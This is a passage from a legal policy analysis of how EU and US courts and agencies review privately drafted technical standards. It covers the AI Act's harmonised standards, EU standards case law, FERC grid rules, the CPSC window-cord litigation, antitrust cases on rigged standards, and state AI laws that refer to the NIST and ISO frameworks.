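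### Extending the idea to other products

About ten EU laws already allow common specifications, including those on medical devices, batteries, machinery and construction products. In May 2025 the European Commission (2025) proposed adding the option to 16 more, covering products such as lifts, radio equipment and protective gear. It wanted the power to act when a standard does not exist, is unavailable or is urgently needed. Its main example was the missing standards based on ISO and IEC texts.

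Some industry representatives told the Commission that common specifications should be a last resort, used only when nobody can develop a harmonised standard in a reasonable time. Kommerskollegium took a similar view and criticised the proposal's conditions as vague because they do not expressly require the Commission to consider harmonised standards first. It also wanted the Commission to coordinate the change with the revision of the 2012 regulation, so that firms would not face two rule changes in quick succession.

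These complaints apply less to the AI Act, under which the Commission must ask for a standard before it can write its own rules. The proposal for other products would give the Commission more freedom, especially because "urgent need" could cover many situations. Engineers have decades of experience with established products such as lifts, so a slow committee will probably produce a good standard eventually. The Commission would have a better reason to step in if a committee delivered a standard that the Commission could not safely cite, but the three proposed conditions concern missing standards and urgency. Unless "unavailable" also covers standards that the Commission has refused to cite, the wider power would do more to speed up market access than to correct bad standards.

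## What the EU courts have decided about standards

A government or firm that loses under these procedures can challenge the Commission's decision in court. The General Court hears most lawsuits against the Commission. The Court of Justice hears appeals and answers questions about EU law from national judges. In the main cases on standards, the judges have decided who may interpret a standard, who may read it and what a government may add to it. They have not yet annulled a citation because a standard's technical content was too weak.

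### James Elliott and the status of standards

James Elliott Construction, an Irish builder, laid the floors of a youth centre in Dublin on crushed rock. Cracks appeared in the floors and ceilings, and nobody could use the building. The builder spent €1.5 million on repairs and in 2008 sought compensation from Irish Asphalt, which had supplied the rock. The Irish High Court found that pyrite, a mineral containing sulphur, had caused the damage. Tests on rock from the building showed that it did not meet EN 13242, a harmonised standard for aggregates, particularly because of its sulphur content.

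The Irish Supreme Court put several questions to the Court of Justice. EN 13242 prescribes a method for measuring sulphur, and the Irish judges asked whether later tests by another method could also prove a breach. They also asked whether they had to presume that rock meeting the standard was fit for sale, and whether the Court of Justice could interpret the standard, since a private body had written it.

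In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court of Justice held that it could interpret a harmonised standard because a cited standard "forms part of EU law". Whether a product qualifies for the presumption of conformity depends on the standard's text, so the text has legal effects even though firms may prove compliance in other ways. The Court also noted that although a private body wrote the standard at issue, EN 13242, the Commission initiated, managed and monitored the work, and the standard had no legal effect until the Commission published its reference.

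The Court then limited the effect of standards in private lawsuits. The EU law behind EN 13242 opened the market to construction products but did not harmonise sales contracts. The Irish judges could therefore accept other test methods, and did not have to presume that the rock was fit for purpose. EN 13242 took its sulphur test from another standard, which CEN had adopted without a request from the Commission. If the Court had made that test binding, a standard the Commission never requested could have determined who paid for the repairs.

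The same reasoning could help the customers of AI providers. An employer whose hiring tool passes over well-qualified women could sue the provider for breach of contract and present evidence that compares only well-qualified applicants, even if the cited standard compares all applicants. The AI Act has wider aims than the old construction law, since it also protects fundamental rights. But the presumption in Article 40 covers only the Act's own requirements, so a provider would probably struggle to extend it to a sales contract. If the employer won, the case would show that the standard's test is weak, but the standard would not change and other providers would keep the presumption.

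Nobody in the Irish case claimed that EN 13242 was defective. The rock had not met the standard, and the Court did not need to decide whether the standard set a sulphur limit. The case is therefore weak evidence of how judges would treat a standard that dangerous products can meet.

Lawyers have disagreed about how far the *James Elliott* ruling goes. Dingemann and Kottmann's *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* (2020) confines it to the Court's power to answer questions from national judges. In *The EP's 'European Standards' Resolution in the wake of James Elliott Construction* (2017), Van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin expected the Court to become more active both in interpreting standards and in judging whether they are lawful. National judges have since relied on the ruling to ask the Court to interpret standards. In *Anstar* (2017), a dispute over anchors for concrete,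 they asked how to decide which products a harmonised standard covers.

The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that the ruling underlined its final responsibility for quality control. The Commission later moved citations from the notices part of the Official Journal to the legislation part, and it says it keeps improving its assessments to avoid legal challenges.

### Germany's case against gaps in construction standards

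Germany used to require extra national tests for some construction products that already met harmonised standards. The Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that this broke EU law, because a Member State may not impose its own extra requirements on such products. From then on, if the German government thought a standard left something out, it had to get the standard changed.

In August 2015 Germany filed formal objections to several of these standards. According to *Construction products*, by the German environment ministry (Bundesumweltministerium), the government saw risks to building safety, the environment and public health. One gap in the standards concerned volatile organic compounds, which floors can release into indoor air.

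In *Commission Decision (EU) 2017/145 of 25 January 2017* (2017), the Commission kept the standards for wood flooring and indoor sports floors in the Official Journal, with a restriction. Germany's objection to the sports-floor standard had referred to a note in the standard's annex that other rules on dangerous substances, including national ones, might also apply. The Commission excluded this note, which removed the reference to national rules and left open the gap that Germany wanted those rules to fill.

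In another objection, Germany argued that the standard for plastic heating oil tanks had no methods for checking whether a tank would stay stable and intact in an earthquake or flood. In *Commission Decision (EU) 2017/1995 of 6 November 2017* (2017), the Commission replied that this was about where people install tanks, while harmonised standards deal with selling them. It held Germany's request to exclude earthquake and flood areas inadmissible, without assessing whether the tanks would survive a flood, and pointed out that Germany could still ban or limit the tanks in those areas.

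Germany sued over the floors on 19 April 2017, according to the Official Journal's notice *Skarga wniesiona w dniu 19 kwietnia 2017 r* (2017), and later over two tank standards. Kottmann, one of its lawyers, later co-wrote the legal opinion that favours a narrow check before citation. The General Court rejected the claim about floors in April 2019 and the claim about tanks that July. The Official Journal's notices of the rulings, *Wyrok Sądu z dnia 10 kwietnia 2019 r* (2019) and *Wyrok Sądu z dnia 9 lipca 2019 r* (2019), list the Commission's duty to give reasons among the issues. Both cases were mainly about the limits of the Commission's and Germany's powers, and the judges did not have to decide whether the products were safe.

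The Court of Justice dismissed Germany's appeals in December 2020, more than five years after the objections. Deutscher Bundestag's *Bauprodukteverordnung und Auswirkungen von jüngsten Urteilen auf Anforderungen an Bauprodukte* (2021) reproduces a question to the government in which members of parliament summarised part of the court's reasoning. They wrote that if a standard does not fully cover a product, the manufacturer can apply for a European Technical Assessment, which is an individual evaluation. The government replied that only the manufacturer can apply, and that applying is voluntary.

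*Surfaces for sports areas*, by the German construction authority DIBt, explains that manufacturers still cannot declare emissions of harmful vapour under the sports-floor standard and would need a separate assessment. A manufacturer whose floor releases a lot of vapour has little reason to get one. Germany also had difficulty acting on its own. In October 2020 a court in Baden-Württemberg struck down some of that state's emission limits for wood panels because state building law gave no basis for them. The federal government still considered such limits necessary, citing many cases of harm in new and renovated buildings.

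The German cases are an imperfect guide to AI because construction law has its own objection procedure. Under Article 18 of the construction products regulation, the test is whether a standard satisfies the Commission's mandate. An AI standard is instead tested against the law itself. A government that objected to the emergency-call standard could therefore argue directly from the AI Act's rule on robustness, and the Commission could not defend the standard by saying that its request had never mentioned children.

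Construction standards also mostly describe how to measure a product's performance, and leave Member States to decide what performance a building needs. The AI Act sets requirements for the system itself, so the Commission would find it harder to dismiss a missing test as a matter of installation or use. But judging by the 2014 ruling, a country that demanded extra tests from every provider whose system met a cited AI standard would probably lose in court, and would have to use the objection or safeguard procedure instead.

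### The cigarette test

A Dutch case tested whether industry influence over a committee can make its standard unlawful. A 2014 EU directive limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that a cigarette may emit, and requires manufacturers to measure them with ISO methods, in which a machine smokes the cigarette. Many filters have tiny holes that let in air and dilute the smoke. Smokers partly cover the holes with their fingers and lips, but the machine leaves them open, so it can record much less than a person inhales.

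Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd, a Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking, and several other organisations asked the national product safety authority to take such cigarettes off the market. The authority refused, and they went to court in Rotterdam. They complained, among other things, that the tobacco industry had taken part in writing the ISO methods. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention, an international treaty, requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's interests. The Rotterdam judges asked the Court of Justice whether the EU rule was valid.

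In February 2022 the Court of Justice upheld the EU rule. It held that the industry's participation in ISO's work was not enough to make the rule invalid under the treaty, because the treaty does not forbid all such participation.

The ruling suggests that a claimant alleging capture cannot win by showing only who sat on the committee, and would have to show that the firms' influence changed the standard's content. For the standard that requires five million past job applications, that evidence would be in the committee's records. The Court was reviewing the EU legislators' choice of ISO's method, not how ISO's committee had worked, so it left open how it would treat proof of actual influence.

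The claimants gained more from a rule about publication. *Is it really all about the money*, a journal article on the future of European standardisation, explains that ISO standards that EU legislation makes mandatory bind the public only if the Official Journal has published them. The Official Journal had not published these methods, so the authority could not hold them against the foundation. Tobacco companies were in a different position because they could get the texts from national standards bodies. The Court left the Rotterdam judges to decide whether the methods in use complied with the rest of the directive, so the claimants could argue about the test itself in a national court.

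It is unclear whether the ruling on the tobacco directive would help someone contesting an AI standard. The Official Journal does not print the text of AI standards either, but providers do not have to follow them, whereas the tobacco directive made ISO's methods compulsory. A rejected job applicant could argue that a court should not hold an unpublished bias test against her. The provider would reply that passing the test only creates a presumption of compliance, which she is free to disprove.

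### Public access and the dispute with ISO and IEC

In 2018 Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, two organisations that campaign for access to public documents, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards. Three were about toy safety, and the other was about nickel in products that touch the skin. The Commission refused in order to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which sell these texts. The campaigners sued, and CEN and 14 national standards bodies asked to support the Commission. The General Court of the European Union ruled for the Commission in 2021.

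The Court of Justice reversed this on 5 March 2024. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because harmonised standards form part of EU law and people need to be able to find out what the law requires. This is a problem for Dingemann and Kottmann's narrow reading of *James Elliott*, because the Court relied on the standards' status as EU law to settle a dispute about access to documents that did not involve questions from national judges.

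The Court ruled that the Commission must release these standards to people who request them. It did not abolish copyright in standards or order anyone to publish them all. Fortuna (2024), in *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding*, reported that the ruling could slow the standards bodies' lucrative business.

By March 2025 the European Commission had received about 350 requests for access to about 500 standards. It gives access through its own reading portal and the platforms of national standards bodies. In one case, described in a decision on access (European Commission, 2025), the Commission's industry department missed the legal deadline. The requester complained on 29 July 2024 and got a link to the portal on 13 November. For one of the standards, on environmental labels, the department held only an English cover and foreword.

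The right of access covers only documents that the Commission holds, so a standards body can avoid disclosure by not sending its texts to the Commission. Kommerskollegium noted that the Commission stopped receiving ISO- and IEC-based standards after the ruling. The ruling opened existing standards to outside criticism, but it also led to a shortage of new ones.

On 6 December 2024, ISO and IEC asked the General Court to annul a Commission decision of 27 September 2024 that granted access to their standards (Official Journal notice *Action brought on 6 December 2024*, 2025). The case was still pending when Kommerskollegium wrote in 2025. If ISO and IEC win, they may start supplying texts again, but the public would probably lose some of the access it gained in 2024. If they lose, they will have to accept public access or give up their place in the EU system.

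The dispute matters less for AI than for medical devices. EN 18286 is a European text, not an ISO or IEC one, and the Commission cited it while the dispute continued. Before the 2024 ruling, the Commission could have refused a researcher's request for the standard. A researcher can now request it and check whether its procedures would catch, for example, a provider that never tests its system on children's voices.

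### Who can challenge the citation of EN 18286

Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which governs lawsuits against EU institutions, gives a claimant two months to ask the General Court to annul a decision. For decisions published in the Official Journal, the court's rules start the two months at the end of the fourteenth day after publication and add ten days for distance. Germany's lawsuit over wood flooring can be used to check this calculation, because the German environment ministry described the day it sued as the deadline.

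| Step | Wood flooring decision | Citation of EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication in the Official Journal | 26 January 2017 | 14 October 2026 |
| End of the fourteenth day after publication | 9 February 2017 | 28 October 2026 |
| Two months later | 9 April 2017 | 28 December 2026 |
| Ten more days for distance | 19 April 2017 | 7 January 2027 |

If the court still counts as it did in 2017, the last day to sue over EN 18286 is Thursday 7 January 2027.

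A Member State could easily bring this case, because governments do not have to show that a decision affects them. It could ask the court to settle the open question of whether Article 40 of the AI Act allows any presumption of conformity for quality management. This is a question of law, so the judges would not need to assess the standard's technical content.

A government that misses the January deadline can still file a formal objection and, if the Commission rejects it, sue over the rejection. Germany did this over standards the Commission had cited years earlier.

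Private claimants face stricter conditions. If a decision does not name them, they must usually show that it concerns them directly and individually. Under the 1963 *Plaumann* test, a decision concerns a person individually only if it affects them because of characteristics that set them apart from everyone else. Few firms could show this for a standard that any provider may use. Since 2009 the treaty has offered an easier route for challenging rules of general application that are not legislation and need no further implementing measures. A citation probably qualifies, since the presumption applies without any further decision, but the claimant must still show a direct effect on its legal position.

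A competitor would find that difficult. The rival with two million past applications, for example, cannot meet a standard requiring five million, but after citation it can still sell its tool and prove compliance by other means, as it could before. Judges might therefore see its loss as purely commercial. The rival's argument would be stronger if its AI were part of a product such as a machine, because a firm that cannot use the cited standards may lose the option of assessing its product itself, which changes its legal duties as well as its costs. A competitor would need to find a comparable legal effect for EN 18286.

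An NGO's own lawsuit would almost certainly fail, since the presumption does not change the NGO's rights or duties. The NGO could not join a government's lawsuit either, because the Court's statute bars private parties from cases between Member States and EU institutions. Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know could sue over access to documents because the Commission had refused their own request. This is one reason campaigners have sued over documents more often than over the quality of a standard.

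An NGO can take the indirect route of the Dutch campaigners by asking a national authority to act against a product and suing in a national court if the authority refuses. National judges cannot declare an EU decision invalid themselves, so if they think a citation may be unlawful, they must ask the Court of Justice. The two-month deadline blocks this route only for claimants who clearly could have sued directly and did not. But the NGO needs a product to complain about, a right to sue under national law and judges who are willing to refer the question. For high-risk AI, it will have little to complain about before December 2027, when the requirements start to apply.

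A claimant can also challenge an old citation during another EU lawsuit, through a plea of illegality. In the hiring example, the Commission might overturn a national ban because the tool met a cited standard. The country that imposed the ban could then sue over that decision and argue that the citation had been unlawful from the start. If the judges agreed, they would disregard the citation in that case, but it would stay in the Official Journal until the Commission removed it.

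People who suffer harm can claim damages from the EU within five years. They would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects individuals, and that the breach caused their loss. For example, a caller whose ambulance came late would have to show that a robust test would have changed the ranking of her call, though she may not know that software ranked it. Dingemann and Kottmann's opinion has a part on liability for citing standards.

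### How closely judges check technical choices

Judges are reluctant to second-guess experts, even when a claimant reaches the right court. When an EU institution has made a complex technical assessment, judges look for a "manifest error", meaning one that is plain without redoing the assessment. They do not ask whether they would have chosen the same test or threshold. The Commission's conclusion usually stands if respectable experts could have reached it.

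This rule would protect most thresholds in AI standards. In a lawsuit over the hiring standard, the judges would probably accept 80% unless the claimant showed that tools meeting it would clearly break discrimination law. A government could persuade the judges that 90% was much better and still lose.

But the judges do check how an institution reached its conclusion. In a 2005 merger case, *Tetra Laval*, the Court of Justice held that they must examine whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes everything relevant, and whether it supports the conclusion. If the Commission's file on the emergency-call standard showed that nobody had asked whose voices the recordings contained, a claimant could argue that the Commission had ignored a relevant fact. Proving this would be easier than proving that the 95% pass mark was wrong.

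In an older example, the Technical University of Munich wanted to import a Japanese electron microscope duty-free, and the Commission refused because it considered a European microscope equivalent. The Commission had relied on a group of experts who lacked the necessary knowledge of the university's scientific fields. In 1991 the Court of Justice declared the decision invalid, partly because the Commission had not examined the matter carefully and impartially, and the judges did not have to compare the microscopes themselves.

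A government could use the same argument against a citation if the officials who assessed the standard lacked expertise in, for example, speech recognition. The Commission's records of who assessed the text and which questions they raised would then matter as much as the text. A claimant might also argue that the Commission had not explained its decision, since it can publish only a sentence or two of reasoning with a citation.

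Technical claims are harder to win because the judges assess a decision on the facts and law at the time the institution made it. If a defect in EN 18286 came to light in 2029, reports from that year would not in themselves make the 2026 citation unlawful. A claimant would have to show that the Commission should have seen the problem in 2026. A government could instead use the new evidence in a formal objection and sue if the Commission rejected the objection.

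The claims that EU judges have upheld so far concerned access to documents and the legal basis for a decision, as in the Latvian lawnmower case, where the Commission had relied on the wrong version of a standard. In the disputes about tanks, floors and cigarettes, someone argued that a standard missed a real danger, but the judges resolved those disputes without deciding whether that was true. There are only a few cases, and claimants tend to choose the legal arguments they expect to win, so this does not prove that a technical claim would fail.

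A lawsuit is also slow. Germany waited almost two years for the General Court's ruling on floors. At that pace, a case filed against the citation of EN 18286 in January 2027 would end around the start of 2029, more than a year after the first high-risk requirements begin to apply. The citation would stay in effect during the case unless the judges suspended it. If the claimant won because the Commission had given poor reasons or consulted the wrong experts, the Commission could reassess the standard, correct the error and cite it again.

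## How United States agencies and courts check private standards

The United States has no equivalent to the European Union's system, in which citation in the Official Journal gives a private standard its legal effect. Congress decides law by law how much weight a private text carries, so the checks differ between industries. A regulator must approve standards for the electric grid before they bind anyone, but the product safety regulator may have to defer to an industry standard that no public body has approved. Competitors can also sue people who rig a standard, and judges can ask whether a private body holds too much public power.

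### Electric-grid standards

In August 2003 a power failure cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. At the time, utilities followed their industry's reliability rules voluntarily. In 2005 Congress created a system of mandatory standards. According to FMLink's *FERC approves 83 NERC reliability standards* (2007), the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) chose the private North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to write the standards in July 2006. Once FERC approves a standard, companies that own, operate or use the high-voltage grid must follow it, and either NERC or FERC can enforce it.

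FERC applies a broader test than the one in Article 10(6) of the EU's 2012 regulation. A grid standard must be "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest". FERC must give due weight to NERC's technical expertise, but may not legally defer to NERC on a standard's effect on competition. Under this test, a regulator reviewing the hiring standard that requires five million past applications would have to decide for itself whether that requirement unfairly harmed smaller suppliers.

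The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has four options when it reviews a standard. It can approve the text, approve it and order changes, ask for more information, or send it back to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) (FERC, 2007). It cannot rewrite the standard itself.

FERC first used these powers on a large scale in March 2007, in Order No. 693, *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007). NERC had submitted 107 standards. FERC approved 83 but ordered NERC to improve 56 of those, and it held back the other 24 until NERC supplied more information. FERC therefore accepted only 27 of the 107 standards, about a quarter, as they stood.

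FERC had a good reason to approve standards it considered deficient, because even a weak grid standard imposes new duties on utilities. A harmonised standard instead gives suppliers a presumption of conformity with requirements that apply anyway. If the European Commission cited the emergency-call standard and asked for better recordings later, suppliers that passed a poor test would have that legal advantage in the meantime. A restriction would suit that case better than approval with a promise of improvement.

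The improvements also came slowly. In its 2013 rule *Retirement of Requirements in Reliability Standards*, FERC counted more than 150 outstanding directives to NERC from Order No. 693 and later decisions. It withdrew 41 of them, expecting little or no effect on reliability, so it had apparently asked for some changes that the grid did not need. More than 100 remained open six years after Order No. 693.

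Companies that must follow grid standards also vote on them. In 2010, after voters rejected a change that FERC had ordered, FERC told NERC to alter its procedures so that a vote could not block a FERC order. The European Commission could face the same resistance if it asked CEN and CENELEC to revise an AI standard, and it would have less power to require the change.

Outsiders can at least read the American standards. FERC's rules require NERC to keep every approved standard publicly available on its website, whereas the European campaigners had to go to court to see four standards.

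### The window-cord rule

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a federal agency, may not issue a safety rule if an industry's voluntary standard would adequately reduce the risk and the industry is likely to substantially comply with it. Nobody has to approve the private standard before it blocks regulation. To issue a rule, the CPSC must find that the standard is inadequate or that too few firms will comply, and defend that finding in court.

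A dispute over window blinds tested this arrangement. Young children can strangle themselves on the cords that raise and lower blinds. In 1996 the Window Covering Manufacturers Association, an industry group, adopted a voluntary standard that limited cord length and required warnings, and it has since revised the standard seven times. The 2018 version removed accessible long cords from blinds sold ready-made, but not from custom-made ones, which account for 44% of units sold and a larger share of revenue.

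The CPSC proposed a rule for custom blinds in January 2022 and adopted it unanimously that November. The rule required cords to be absent, inaccessible or no longer than eight inches. The manufacturers sued, and the D.C. Circuit decided the case in *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2023).

The manufacturers argued, among other things, that the CPSC had no good grounds for finding the voluntary standard inadequate, but the judges disagreed. The 2018 version let customers override the default design and choose a cord long enough to wrap around a child's neck. For blinds with a continuous loop, it relied on a device that holds the loop tight against the wall, which customers had to install themselves. The updated 2022 standard kept this approach and let some blinds expose up to 36 inches of cord when pulled.

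The tension device has the same weakness as the passwords in EN 18031, the European cybersecurity standard. Both texts describe a safeguard that works when used but let the user leave it out.

The manufacturers also complained that the agency had relied on old data and speculation. The judges required only evidence that a reasonable person could accept as adequate. Quoting an older case, they said that agencies need not experiment to predict that "an unsupported stone will fall". They also accepted the CPSC's view that the risk should be eliminated, not just reduced. European lawyers disagree about this kind of value judgement in citation decisions.

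Even so, the court struck down the rule for three other reasons.

- The CPSC had based its estimate of benefits on 209 deaths and near-deaths between 2009 and 2021, but had not published the incident reports during the rulemaking. It gave the manufacturers about a third of them, heavily redacted, only after they filed requests under freedom of information law.
- It had estimated the cost of changing custom blinds from the prices of ready-made blinds, which are cheaper.
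- It gave firms 180 days to comply, against the advice of at least 401 industry commenters, the federal Small Business Administration and its own staff. It relied on one manufacturer, who said that the change would be painless.

As a result, the safety standard for custom blinds remained one that the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) had found inadequate, and the court had agreed with that finding. According to Product Safety Letter's *Court Vacates CPSC Rule on Custom Window Coverings over Process* (2023), the CPSC could write a new rule addressing the court's concerns, and the 2022 version of the industry standard was to take effect in June 2024.

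The Window Covering Manufacturers Association's *U.S. Court of Appeals Vacates Consumer Product Safety Commission Rule* calls the standard a success that has greatly reduced incidents. The Consumer Federation of America replies that children continued to die, including a two-year-old in July 2023. One death cannot show whether the standard works, and the blind may have been an older one that no new rule would have covered. The CPSC's data do not settle the question either, because the agency could not tell whether the blind was ready-made or custom in 123 of the 209 incidents.

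The case is still a better test of a private standard than any of the European judgments, because the judges considered whether a product could meet the standard and remain dangerous. But they were reviewing a public agency's finding. Parents who thought the standard was too weak could not have gotten the same review by suing over the standard itself, and an agency without the staff to collect injury reports and survey prices might never make such a finding.

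An AI regulator under a law like this would struggle to challenge the emergency-call standard because it would need records of wrongly ranked calls, an estimate of the resulting harm and a defensible figure for the cost of better testing. The European Commission can refuse to cite a standard before anyone suffers harm, without proving that its own rule would be worth the cost.

### Antitrust suits against people who rig a standard

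Under American competition law, a firm that loses business to a rigged standard may claim three times its loss. In two cases from the 1980s, the Supreme Court set out who can be liable.

*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a safety device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market, and Hydrolevel began selling a version with a time delay. A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the engineering society's boiler code, which most states had adopted as law. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman and helped plan a letter asking the society whether the code allowed a delay. The society passed the letter to the chairman, who drafted an unfavourable reply, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used it to persuade customers that Hydrolevel's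 product was unsafe.

The Supreme Court held the engineering society liable, even though it had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it. Its volunteers had acted with its apparent authority, and the Court reasoned that liability would give the society a reason to prevent such abuse. The volunteers carried out the scheme through a letter interpreting the code, after the committee had finished writing it. A review that ends when a regulator approves the text, as it does with citation, would have missed the scheme.

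In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the drafters had followed every rule. Builders run electrical wiring through steel pipes, and Indian Head made plastic ones. In 1980, a panel of the National Fire Protection Association, whose electrical code many states and cities adopt as law, proposed to allow plastic pipes, subject to approval at the association's annual meeting. Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, and paid more than $100,000 for their membership and expenses. Allied Tube alone brought 155 of them. Group leaders directed the voting with walkie-talkies and hand signals, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

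The jury found that Allied Tube had broken none of the association's rules and had acted partly because it believed plastic pipes were unsafe, but that it had still subverted the process. The jury put Indian Head's lost profits at $3.8 million before trebling. Allied Tube argued that it was trying to influence the governments that would adopt the code, and American law protects lobbying from antitrust claims. The Supreme Court rejected this defence. Firms may present evidence and argue for their product in a private committee, but they risk liability if they fill it with voters who share their financial interest.

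The judgment awarded Indian Head damages only for sales it lost because the private code itself excluded its pipes, not for sales it lost because governments made the code law. The lobbying protection would therefore probably apply if a large AI developer persuaded a legislature to write its preferred test into a statute.

An antitrust suit also lets the claimant's lawyers demand emails, travel bills and voting instructions, and question witnesses under oath. The rival with two million job applications could use these powers to find out who proposed the figure of five million and why. The European Commission, by contrast, has said it holds no documents on the affiliations of JTC 21's experts.

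But the claimant must be a business that the standard harmed and that can afford years in court. If all the suppliers on a committee agreed on an error rate that suited their existing products, they would injure the public without excluding a competitor, and there might be nobody with a claim. In 2004 Congress also limited what standards bodies generally owe to the actual loss, if they notify the government of their work. This limit does not protect firms that take part in the committees.

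### How much power a private body may hold

In a separate line of cases, American judges ask whether the Constitution allows a private body to exercise public authority at all. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners fix working hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later, it upheld another coal law because the industry's boards only proposed prices and a federal commission set them. Since then, courts have mostly asked whether the private body remains subordinate to a public one. Inside Global Tech (2025) summarises the resulting doctrine as barring federal agencies from delegating their sovereign powers to private individuals or organisations.

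The most recent major test was the Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telecoms companies pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for groups such as rural households and schools. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set up a private non-profit that calculates the companies' contribution rate. According to Venable (2025), the non-profit follows a formula in the FCC's regulations, and the agency can review and change the result before it takes effect.

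Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, contested the rate. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit found the scheme unconstitutional because Congress had given the FCC wide power and the FCC had relied on the private company (Weil, 2025). It held that the combination was enough, even if neither step was unlawful by itself. The Supreme Court reversed the decision six to three, concluding that "no impermissible transfer of authority has occurred" (quoted in Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC’s Universal Service Fund*, 2025).

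The facts are close to those of *Meroni*, the scrap-metal case that the High Authority lost because it had adopted private bodies' figures without being able to add to them. The FCC can change its private company's figure, but the figure counts as approved if the FCC does nothing for 14 days. American judges therefore put more weight on an agency's power to intervene than on how often it does. The formula also leaves the company little to decide, whereas a committee that chooses how much bias a hiring tool may show has far more discretion. The ruling therefore offers limited support to a legislature that wants to make such a committee's choice binding.

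Three days after the ruling, the Supreme Court told appeals courts to reconsider their decisions on the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private body that writes safety and anti-doping rules for racing. The Fifth Circuit had struck down the original law in 2022 because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which supervised the authority, could not reject or change a rule that was consistent with the law, even if it disagreed with the policy. Congress then gave the FTC the power to change the rules.

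FERC's inability to rewrite grid standards is probably not a constitutional weakness under the horseracing cases, because FERC can reject a standard on policy grounds and order NERC to address a specific problem, which the FTC could not do under the original racing law. Under a narrow reading of Article 10(6), the European Commission's position looks more like the FTC's before that law was amended, since the Commission could check a standard against the request but would have to accept the committee's choices.

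Courts use the doctrine to check who makes the final decision, not whether the decision is good. An agency that carefully reads and approves a captured standard would satisfy the doctrine.

### State laws that refer to AI frameworks

No federal law requires AI firms to follow a private standard or gives them a legal presumption for doing so. Some states have instead pointed to existing documents, most often the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, and ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard that the European Commission found unsuitable for the AI Act. NIST is a federal agency, so only the ISO text is privately drafted. Both documents mainly describe how an organisation should manage risk, and neither sets an acceptable error rate.

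*Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's survey for the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, describes five states' approaches. Colorado has since changed its law.

| State | Effect of following outside frameworks | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado (2024 law) | Deployers had to align their risk management with a recognised framework; alignment also supported a legal defence | Replaced in May 2026 before it took effect |
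| Texas | Can support a defence against the state attorney general | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California | No defence; large developers must disclose how they use such standards | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York | No defence; developers must disclose how they handle such standards | Enacted |
| Montana | No defence; deployers must consider such standards for AI in critical infrastructure | Enacted |

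Colorado's 2024 law would have come closest to the European presumption. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), it would have let a company using AI for important decisions about people show reasonable care by running a programme consistent with the NIST framework. A federal court blocked enforcement in April 2026 while a lawsuit was pending (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The governor signed a replacement on 14 May, and Morrison Foerster (2026) confirmed that the original would never apply.

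Colorado's new AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The law focuses on informing consumers and drops the requirement for risk management programmes. GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor, says that following NIST or ISO/IEC 42001 is no longer a legal defence in Colorado.

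That leaves Texas as the only one of the five states with such a defence in force. To use it, a company must have discovered the violation itself, for instance through an internal review, while substantially complying with NIST's guidance for generative AI or another nationally or internationally recognised framework. The law's prohibitions also mostly concern developing or using AI with harmful intent. A hiring tool would not break the law just because it shortlisted fewer well-qualified women, so its provider would seldom need the defence.

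No Texas official vets the frameworks beforehand. The legislature named one NIST document, in whatever version is most recent, so NIST can change what the defence requires without a vote in Texas. Other frameworks must be "recognised", and a judge would have to decide what that word covers after the attorney general had brought a case. An industry group could write a lenient framework, persuade enough companies to adopt it and argue that it was nationally recognised.

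Texas courts apply their own strict rule when the state delegates power to private bodies. In 1997 the state's Supreme Court struck down a law that let a foundation of cotton growers charge other growers for pest control, partly because the state supervised the foundation too little. But a company relying on the Texas AI defence would have no reason to challenge the law that provides it, and the attorney general would be unlikely to do so.

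Lawmakers elsewhere have proposed stronger versions. Fryc describes a Washington State bill that would presume that a company complies if it follows the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001. A New York bill would let the state's attorney general designate acceptable frameworks, which would at least make a public official responsible for the choice. Most of the bills do not specify who decides whether a framework qualifies.

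American courts can also use a standard as evidence in an ordinary injury lawsuit, even without an AI law. Fryc notes that judges often treat industry standards as strong evidence of reasonable care. They do not have to treat the standards as conclusive. In the 1932 *T.J. Hooper* case, two tugboats lost barges in a storm because they lacked working radios that would have received a weather warning. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but the appeals court held these tugs' owners liable because a whole industry may be slow to adopt needed safety measures.

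Courts have also allowed punitive damages, which punish serious misconduct, against manufacturers that met industry standards but knew of a remaining danger or resisted a safer design for economic reasons. A jury could therefore conclude that the emergency-call test was too weak and that the supplier knew it. The verdict would bind only the parties, and before suing, the injured caller would have to discover that software had ranked her call. But the supplier could not rely on a presumption of conformity, and its internal emails about the missing accents could become evidence.

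### The White House accord

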